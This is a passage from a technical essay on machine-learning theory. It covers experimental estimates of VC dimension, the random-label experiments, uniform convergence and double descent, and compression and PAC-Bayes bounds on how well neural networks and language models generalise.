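The method needs the largest possible difference between the two error rates, but training may not find the weights that produce it. The average difference is then too low, and the estimated VC dimension is lower than it would be with perfect training.

The sine classifier, which has infinite VC dimension, shows how large the error can be. It shatters almost any set of real inputs, because the signs of $\sin(\alpha x)$ take every combination as $\alpha$ grows. The true largest difference is therefore 1 for every $m$. But each labeling of 40 inputs occurs for only about one in $2^{40}$ (roughly a trillion) values of $\alpha$. A search that stops after a million values will usually find a much smaller difference, and fitting the curve to it will give a modest, finite VC dimension.

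This problem is hard to avoid for multilayer networks. Blum and Rivest showed that no efficient method can always fit the data, even with three threshold units, and their result also applies to the training step here.

Even if the bound only needs to cover classifiers that training might return, the experiment doesn't measure the capacity of that smaller class. A training method that does badly on random labels may do well on labels with a pattern, so on real data it may return classifiers that it never came near in the experiment. The VC inequality needs a limit on capacity that covers every classifier training might return, including these.

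An experiment that underestimates the VC dimension can make a bound much too small. Suppose one estimated the VC dimension of the threshold network with 300 hidden units at 50,000. With a million training examples, the VC inequality would then limit the gap between training error and true error to about 0.48. But the VC dimension of this network is proven to be at least 235,200, and that value gives a limit of 0.86, so the guarantee of 0.48 would be unjustified.

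### Choosing the sample sizes

Random variation between samples also affects the estimate. Vapnik and colleagues used evenly spaced sample sizes with the same number of repetitions at each. *Measuring the VC-Dimension Using Optimized Experimental Design* (Shao, Cherkassky and Li, 2000) showed that uneven spacing and unequal numbers of repetitions give more accurate estimates in simulations.

The choice of sample sizes seems to matter because the curve is more sensitive to the VC dimension $d$ at some values of $m$ than at others. If $d$ rises from 100 to 110, the curve rises by 0.037 at $m = 100$ but only by 0.011 at $m = 1{,}000$. At $m = 40$ it doesn't move, because both values of $d$ give a difference of 1. From very small samples we can tell only that $d$ is large, and with very large samples a little noise in the average changes the estimate a lot.

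### A guarantee for the estimate

An estimate that fluctuates can't simply replace $d$ in the VC inequality. McDonald and colleagues therefore proved a bound on its error. Let $k$ be the number of sample sizes and $r$ the number of repetitions at each, so that the experiment takes $rk$ training runs. If $rk$ is large enough, the estimate $\hat d$ satisfies

$$P\big(|\hat d-d|>\Delta\big)\;\le\;13\exp\!\left(-\frac{rk\,c_2\,\Delta^2}{36{,}864}\right),$$

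where $c_2$ measures how steeply the curve responds to changes in $d$. The proof also requires a known upper limit on $d$. To use the estimate, one puts $\hat d+\Delta$ into the VC inequality and adds the probability above to the chance of failure. With $\hat d = 11$, $\Delta = 1$ and 1,000 training examples, the bound on the gap is then 0.28, compared with 0.27 when $d$ is known to be 11.

For $d = 11$, the factor $c_2$ is at most about 0.0014, so guaranteeing an error of at most 1 with 95% confidence takes more than 100 million training runs. In practice the estimates fluctuate far less than the proof's bound allows, and the constants in the proof are probably very loose.

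A more basic limitation is the assumption that the measured averages equal $\Phi_d(m)$ plus noise that averages to zero. This requires the curve to be exact for the class in question and training to find the largest difference. The theorem covers only random error, which more runs can reduce. If training keeps missing the best weights, or the curve has the wrong constants, more runs only bring the estimate closer to a wrong value.

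McDonald and colleagues' proof that the estimate converges to the true VC dimension is disputed. Mpoudeu (2017), in *Use Of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension in Model Selection*, wrote that a result they borrowed doesn't fill a gap in their argument, and doubted from simulations that the estimate converges to the true value. But Mpoudeu and Clarke (2018), in *Model Selection via the VC Dimension*, credited McDonald and colleagues with having established that convergence.

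### A version for regression

Mpoudeu and Clarke think the original estimator never became popular because it was too unstable, which they blame on a theoretical curve that doesn't follow the measured differences closely enough. They derived a new curve for regression, where the output is a number. Their version of the estimator divides the range of possible losses into intervals and tests the model fitted to each half of the data on the other half. It also adjusts the constant in front of the curve to fit the data and adds a second round of resampling to steady the averages.

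Mpoudeu and Clarke use the estimate to choose among models of increasing size, picking the model whose known VC dimension is closest to it. For linear regression, this dimension is the number of parameters. In two of Mpoudeu's simulations with 60 parameters, the estimates were 57 and 59. Mpoudeu and Clarke report that their method compares well with standard ways of choosing a model, such as cross-validation, and rarely gives bizarre results. Mpoudeu advises treating the estimate as a lower bound when data are limited.

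However, they no longer estimate quite the VC dimension. Mpoudeu describes the target as the VC dimension of the process that generated the data, whereas the VC dimension of a class of functions doesn't depend on any data. Good results in choosing a regression model are therefore weak evidence that the method could measure the capacity of a neural network.

*Model Selection and Error Estimation* (Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, 2002) considers skipping the VC dimension and using the largest difference between the errors on two halves of the real training data as a penalty for complexity. This needs no fitted curve, so it avoids the problem of the constants. But training still has to find the largest difference, and the penalty is too small if it doesn't.

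### Multilayer networks

Vapnik and colleagues measured linear classifiers, and there seem to be no established measurements for multilayer networks. The size of the experiment is one obstacle. For the threshold network with 300 hidden units, the fitted curve stays at 1 until each sample has at least 117,600 examples. Ten sample sizes with twenty repetitions each would require 200 training runs, most of them on several hundred thousand randomly labelled examples. Current hardware can do this for such a small network, but the result would depend on the constants and on how well training works.

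*A Capacity Scaling Law for Artificial Neural Networks* (Friedland and Krell, 2017) instead calculates two capacities for networks of threshold units. One is a variant of the VC dimension that excludes specially structured inputs. The other is the number of inputs at which a network has a 50% chance of fitting a given labeling. For a single unit, this number is twice the VC dimension.

A simpler experiment can give a reliable lower bound. The experimenter labels 50,000 fixed inputs at random, trains the network until it fits every label, and repeats this with new random labels for ten runs in total. If the network could produce fewer than half of all labelings of these inputs, it would succeed in all ten runs with probability below 1 in 1,000. Ten successes are strong evidence that it can produce at least half of them, which by the Sauer–Shelah lemma requires a VC dimension of at least 25,000.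 Imperfect training can make the test fail, but it can't make the bound too high.

Large networks often pass tests of this kind. Many of those in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) fitted random labels perfectly. According to the fitted curve, such a result would imply a VC dimension of at least 50,000, twice what the lemma supports. A failure to fit the labels does not establish an upper bound, because better training might have succeeded.

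## How well the bounds predict the test error of trained networks

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels and 10,000 test images. A ReLU network with 784 inputs, 300 hidden units and one output unit can learn to answer a yes-or-no question about them, such as whether the digit is even, and typically gets around 98% of new images right. The layer-by-layer count shows that its VC dimension is at most 7.1 million. With that figure, the VC inequality guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 between training error and error on new images only if there are about six billion training images, 100,000 times as many as MNIST has.

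A sharper upper bound on the VC dimension would not make the guarantee useful. Three ReLUs can produce a narrow ridge that is positive on a hyperplane and zero a short distance away, so Baum's construction for threshold units also works with 100 ridges in place of slabs. The network therefore shatters any 156,800 points in general position. The VC inequality depends on the number of ways the network can label $2m = 120{,}000$ points. Because this is fewer than 156,800 points, all $2^{120{,}000}$ labelings are possible, and the bound on the gap is 1.18. Even if the VC dimension were exactly 156,800, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 would take 132 million images.

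Physicists had the same problem with much smaller networks. In *Multivariate Analysis from a Statistical Point of View* (2003), Cranmer considered the networks of 100 to 1,000 weights that particle physicists used to pick out interesting collisions. Using the bounds of order $W^2$ and $W^4$ for sigmoid networks, Cranmer put the VC dimension as high as $10^{12}$ and the number of examples needed above $10^{13}$, when a typical training set had $10^5$. These figures are so large mainly because the $W^4$ bound is loose. For $10^5$ examples and 32-bit weights, the formula for finite classes limits the gap between training and test error to 0.33 with 1,000 weights and 0.11 with 100.

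The VC inequality is informative when the VC dimension is small enough relative to the number of training examples. In *PhysicsGP*, Cranmer and Bowman calculated that, for a VC dimension of 200 and 100,000 examples, it limits the gap between training and test error to about 12%. They still called such bounds "frequently irrelevant", because many popular methods have a huge or infinite VC dimension.

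The 10,000 MNIST test images are enough to measure a trained network's test error to within 0.014 with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality and without the VC inequality. But Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, point out that such a measurement has little value as a theory, because it doesn't explain why the error is low or predict how it would change with a different network. A bound too loose to estimate the error can still do some of this if it rises and falls with the actual gap between training and test error.

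### Random labels

The best-known evidence against the VC dimension as an explanation of generalisation comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one and retrained the networks with the same settings. The table gives results for four networks trained without weight decay or other explicit measures against overfitting. With the true labels, all four reached 100% accuracy on the training images.

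| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

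On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing, compared with 59.8% when it was trained on the true labels. Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor.

A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of examples has the same value for the true labels and the random ones. It has to hold for random labels, on which the small Inception network has a gap of 0.90. So, barring a very unlucky sample, any valid bound of this kind must be at least 0.90 for this network and 50,000 examples. (With two classes instead of ten, the figure would be 0.5.) The gap on the true labels was 0.14, so no such bound could have been close to it. The same is true of bounds that also depend on the training method but not on the labels,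 since Zhang and colleagues didn't change the method.

The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or on the trained weights. It is also consistent with the VC inequality, which does not guarantee a small gap between training and test error for a class this rich.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the results with random labels are evidence against the idea that gradient descent reaches only a small part of the class, with a low VC dimension. If it did, the gap between training and test error would be small for random labels too, and the networks would have failed to fit them. This argument is convincing if gradient descent reaches the same part of the class whatever the data. But the part it reaches on photographs with true labels could still be much smaller than the part it reaches on noise.

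Zhang and colleagues also randomised only a fraction of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, but their test error rose steadily with the noise. When a network fits noisy labels perfectly and still predicts well, Sterkenburg and colleagues call this benign interpolation. They note that the gap between training and test error then has a minimum size. If noise makes even the best possible classifier wrong on 10% of new examples, a network with zero training error has a gap of at least 0.1, however large the training set. This rules out a bound that shrinks to zero as the data grow, for a method that keeps fitting all the noise. Their conclusion that bounds on the gap must be vacuous here is too strong, because a limit of 0.12 on a gap of 0.10 would be very informative.

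### Ranking networks by their gap

For structural risk minimisation, a bound only has to rank classes in the right order. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested about 40 complexity measures by this standard. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three options each: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay and optimiser. They stopped training each network at the same low training loss, so nearly all had more than 99% training accuracy.

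Each measure's score is a rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every pair of networks. It is 1 if the network with the higher complexity always has the larger generalisation gap, and $-1$ if it always has the smaller one.

| Measure | $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 |
| Path norm | 0.373 |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.073 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 |
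| Upper bound on the VC dimension | −0.251 |
| Distance of the weights from their initial values | −0.263 |
| Bound from the spectral norms of the layers | −0.537 |

Sharpness is higher when a smaller change to the weights is enough to push the training error above 10%. The path norm is computed by multiplying the squared weights along each path through the network and adding up the products. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input.

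The VC measure is the bound by Bartlett and colleagues, which Jiang and colleagues extended to pooling layers and more than two classes. It put more pairs of networks in the wrong order than in the right one. It depends only on the architecture, so it doesn't change with the other five settings. For pairs that differed only in depth, $\tau$ was $-0.909$, so the deeper network had the smaller gap about 95% of the time. All the networks fit their training data about equally well, so structural risk minimisation would have picked one of the shallowest, and those tended to have the largest gaps.

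This result did not hold in the experiments on graph networks, where the gap grew with both depth and width. A measure that always rises with depth therefore can't correctly predict the gap in both settings.

Dziugaite and colleagues thought that averages over many settings hide failures. They trained networks 10,000 times on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and compared pairs of settings that differed in only one respect. For each pair, they counted how often a measure predicted the direction in which the gap changed, using ten random seeds per setting, and they judged the measure by its worst pair. Each of the 24 measures got the direction wrong for every seed on at least one pair. The only VC-type measure among them was the square root of the number of parameters divided by $m$.

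Most measures predicted the effect of adding training data, but all of them had difficulty predicting the effects of depth and width. Width made little difference to the generalisation gap, which changed by clearly more than the noise in only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between different widths. The VC bound for these architectures, however, always increases with width.

### The classifiers that gradient descent returns

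After Zhang and colleagues' paper, many researchers tried to apply the classical argument to a smaller class, containing only the networks that gradient descent would return on realistic data. All VC bounds rely on a step called uniform convergence, which shows that training and test error are close for every classifier in a class at once. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) showed that applying this step to the smaller class can fail even when we know exactly which networks are in it.

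Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a short signal part and a long noise part. The signal is $2yu$, where $y = \pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$. The noise consists of $D$ independent normal variables, each with variance $32/D$. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step, which adds up the $m$ training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The weights on the signal are then $2mu$, and the weights on the noise are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

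On a new input, the signal shifts the output by 4 towards the correct label. The noise adds a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{m/D}$, which is 1 if $D = 1{,}024\,m$. The classifier is then wrong on about one new input in 30,000. On a training input, the noise also shifts the output towards the correct label, because the weights contain that same noise vector, and the total shift is about $4 + 32 = 36$.

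Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input, while keeping the signals and labels, changes the output to about $4 - 32 = -28$, so the classifier gets every altered input wrong. Yet the altered sample is as probable as the original, since normal noise is symmetric. A uniform bound can exclude a small fraction $\delta$ of all possible samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, some sample and its altered version both remain. The bound must then cover a classifier whose error is nearly 0 on new data and 1 on the altered sample, so it can't be much below 1.

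Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell steadily as they added training data. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the trained network misclassified all of them, even with about 60,000 points.

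In both examples the classifier does worse on the altered sample than on new data. A guarantee against overfitting only has to rule out a classifier doing better on its training sample than on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem applies only to bounds that limit the gap in both directions, but add that existing techniques do this. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

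*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2019) avoids the problem by applying uniform convergence to a simpler surrogate classifier that behaves much like the trained one on both training and test data. In the linear example, the surrogate could be the trained classifier with all its noise weights set to zero. It would then have only a few weights and disagree with the original on about one new input in 30,000. The paper obtains non-vacuous bounds for a method that fits its training data perfectly, where the usual VC bounds are vacuous. This approach requires showing that the surrogate and the original agree on new data, which is easy when the noise has a known distribution but much harder for photographs.

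### Points in general position

Exceptional sets of inputs can determine a network's VC dimension, so a smaller number might describe typical inputs better. Cranmer suggested $2W+1$, citing a review by Eduardo Sontag for the claim that shattered sets with more points than this have measure zero, which means random inputs would never form one.

The outputs of a sigmoid network change continuously with its inputs, so if the network shatters a set of points, it also shatters every set close enough to it. The shattered sets of a given size, if there are any, therefore fill a region of positive volume, though for bit extraction this region is extremely small. Sontag proved in 1997 that for any architecture with $W$ parameters and units such as sigmoids, there is at least one set of $2W+2$ points in general position that it can't shatter. This is similar to Cover's result that a single threshold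 unit can fit random labels on almost two points per parameter.

One also cannot replace $d$ with $2W+1$ in the VC inequality. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of labelings only if the class shatters no set of a given size, and a class that fails to shatter a particular set may miss only one of its labelings. Even if the substitution were allowed, it would help only when there are many more examples than weights. For Cranmer's networks with 1,000 weights and $10^5$ examples, it would limit the gap to 0.33. For the MNIST network, $2W+1$ is 471,603, and the bound would still be vacuous.

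### The size of the weights

Peter Bartlett made a more successful attempt in a 1998 paper, where he argued that the size of the weights matters more than the size of the network, as the paper's title puts it. Suppose that the magnitudes of the weights into each sigmoid unit add up to at most $A$. For a network with one hidden layer, $n$ inputs and $m$ training examples, the test error exceeds an estimate from the training data by at most about $A^3\sqrt{(\ln n)/m}$, ignoring constants and some logarithms. The estimate counts a training example as an error if the network gets it wrong or gets it right by only a small margin. The bound doesn't depend on the number of hidden units, but it grows quickly with $A$. With 784 inputs and 60,000 examples, the expression falls below 1 only if $A$ is less than about 4.6, so the magnitudes of the 784 weights into each hidden unit must add up to less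 than that.

Support vector machines, which choose the linear classifier with the widest margin between the classes, show why such bounds are attractive. Dziugaite and colleagues consider a case where the test error stays the same as features are added to the inputs. The VC dimension grows with every feature, so it can't explain the constant error. A bound based on the width of the margin can, because it doesn't depend on the number of features.

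Bounds of this kind pass the random-label test in principle, since a network may need larger weights to fit noise than to fit real labels, but they have done badly in practice for deep networks. The bound from spectral norms had the worst score in the table above. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, one image at a time, and found that the test error fell with the number of examples like $m^{-0.43}$. Two well-known bounds based on the size of the weights rose at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$, or nearly fivefold for ten times as much data, because the weights moved further from their starting values when there were more examples. A VC bound was much too large, but apart from a logarithm it falls like $m^{-0.5}$, which is close to the measured $m^{-0.43}$.

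### Double descent

Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that, for several methods including neural networks, test error falls twice as a model gets larger, a pattern they called double descent. The error first falls and then rises as the model begins to fit noise, as in the classical picture. It peaks where the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

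Least squares shows how test error can rise and then fall as parameters are added. Take 100 examples with noisy numerical labels and $p$ independent, normally distributed features. If $p$ is below 99, the label noise adds $p/(99-p)$ to the expected squared error on new data, in units of the noise variance. If $p$ is above 101, many choices of weights fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, as Zhang and colleagues explain, because every step adds a combination of the training inputs. The noise then adds $100/(p-101)$ to the expected error.

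| Features $p$ | Added error from noise |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Near $p = 100$, the method has hardly any choice of weights and needs very large ones to fit the noise. With 1,000 features, it can spread the noise over many small weights. Part of the total error comes from shrinking the true signal, and this part grows with $p$ in this model, so whether the second descent goes lower than the first depends on the data.

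The VC bound for the whole class only rises with $p$, but Vladimir Cherkassky and Eng Hock Lee argue, in papers since 2022, that VC theory fully explains double descent given the right dimension. Vapnik had shown that linear classifiers with margin $\gamma$, on inputs inside a ball of radius $R$, have VC dimension at most one more than the smaller of $R^2/\gamma^2$ and the number of features. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, this bound is 101 even with a million features. In their account, the number of features sets the dimension during the first descent, and the size of the weights sets it during the second, when adding features shrinks the weights and therefore the bound. Cherkassky and Lee applied this to support vector machines, least squares and multilayer networks.

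For linear classifiers on fixed features, the explanation is plausible and agrees with the least-squares example. It extends VC theory, and Vapnik made this extension long before deep learning. But the dimension it uses depends on the margin, and so on the labels, and is no longer a property of the architecture. This is why Zhang and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to it. Vapnik's theorem also assumes fixed features, whereas training a multilayer network changes the features as well as the weights on them. The size of the last layer's weights can still track the test error in such a network, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a bound on that error.

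Zhang and colleagues doubted that small weights are the main reason for good generalisation. On MNIST, preprocessing the images with wavelets halved the test error of a kernel method from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the norm of its solution rose from 220 to 390. This evidence is limited because preprocessing can also change the radius $R$, and Vapnik's bound depends on both the norm and $R$.

Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a related 2023 argument by Alicia Curth and others. They argue that measuring complexity by an effective number of parameters removes the second descent and restores the classical curve for several of the simpler methods in Belkin's study. Curth and colleagues did not cover deep learning.

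### Bounds from short descriptions

Another approach returns to the union bound for finite classes. Fix a code for describing classifiers before looking at the data, and give a classifier with a description of $B$ bits a share $2^{-B}$ of the permitted failure probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier then satisfies

$$\text{test error} - \text{training error} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

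The bound is useful only if the trained network is extremely compressible. For 60,000 images, it is below 1 if the description is shorter than about 173,000 bits, or 0.73 bits for each weight of the MNIST network. A guarantee of 0.1 requires a description of at most about 1,730 bits, the length of two or three sentences of plain text.

This bound does distinguish between real and random labels. Random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images contain 166,000 bits of information. A network that reproduces them needs a description at least about that long in any code, because anyone with the images and the network could recover the labels. The bound is then at least 1.07, so it is vacuous for random labels, from which nothing can be learned. A network that fits the real labels may have a shorter description.

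In 2017 Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used a related method, PAC-Bayes, to compute non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to networks with random noise in their weights. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained tighter bounds for image classifiers in 2022 by compressing the networks, and extended the approach to language models in 2024. They trained a model the size of GPT-2, restricting it to a small number of adjustable directions, and then compressed it. Their best bound on the loss was about 12 bits per token, which is far above the model's actual loss but isn't vacuous, because guessing uniformly among the 50,257 possible tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits.

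That first result treated documents as the independent examples. A second paper from 2024 uses an inequality for dependent sequences to count every token, which extends the bounds to models with up to 70 billion parameters and requires much less compression. The guarantee is weaker, because it limits the expected error on the next token only after the contexts in the training text, not after the contexts of new documents. In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues refined this approach for models whose training data grow in proportion to their size. They found that the bound on the gap shrinks as the models get larger, whereas a VC bound for a fixed training set would suggest the opposite.

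### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a coauthor of Lotfi's papers, argued in 2025 that deep learning is less mysterious than its reputation suggests, because older bounds of this kind already apply to it. He argued that benign interpolation needs only a flexible class of models, training that fits the data, and a preference for simple solutions among those that fit. Simpler models such as Gaussian processes can also fit random labels and generalise well on real ones.

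Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the classical theorems are true and that deep learning doesn't contradict them. They object to how newer accounts use the word "simple". In VC theory, simplicity is a property of a class, and a theorem connects it to the gap between training and test error whatever the data are like. In the newer accounts, it is a property of a single network, such as having small weights or a short description. But a description that is short in one code can be long in another. The compression bound holds for any code chosen beforehand, but it is tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in that code. Lotfi and colleagues attribute these short descriptions to the large amount of structure in real datasets. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this is an assumption about the data, and that it is what needs to be explained.

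Both sides have a point, and they are answering different questions. A particular network can be certified if its description turned out to be short, whatever the reason. Wilson is right that this takes no new theory, but the theory it uses is the union bound with unequal shares, which does not involve the VC dimension. To predict which architecture will generalise better before training it, one would need to know how compressible the trained network will be, and no existing theorem provides that for deep networks.

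In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter said that a satisfactory bound should be small, change with width and depth as the actual gap between training and test error does, apply to the network as trained, grow with the proportion of random labels, and shrink at the right rate with more data. No bound met all five conditions then, and none seems to now. In July 2026 Zhao still described uniform bounds as potentially valid but numerically loose for models that fit their data perfectly.

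A large language model that sees most of its training text only once can't memorise a passage before being scored on it, so its loss on each new batch estimates its loss on fresh text from the same source. The gap between training and test loss is therefore small for a reason that has little to do with capacity. Memorisation can again widen the gap when developers train for many passes over a limited set of examples, as they often do when adapting a model to a specialised task.
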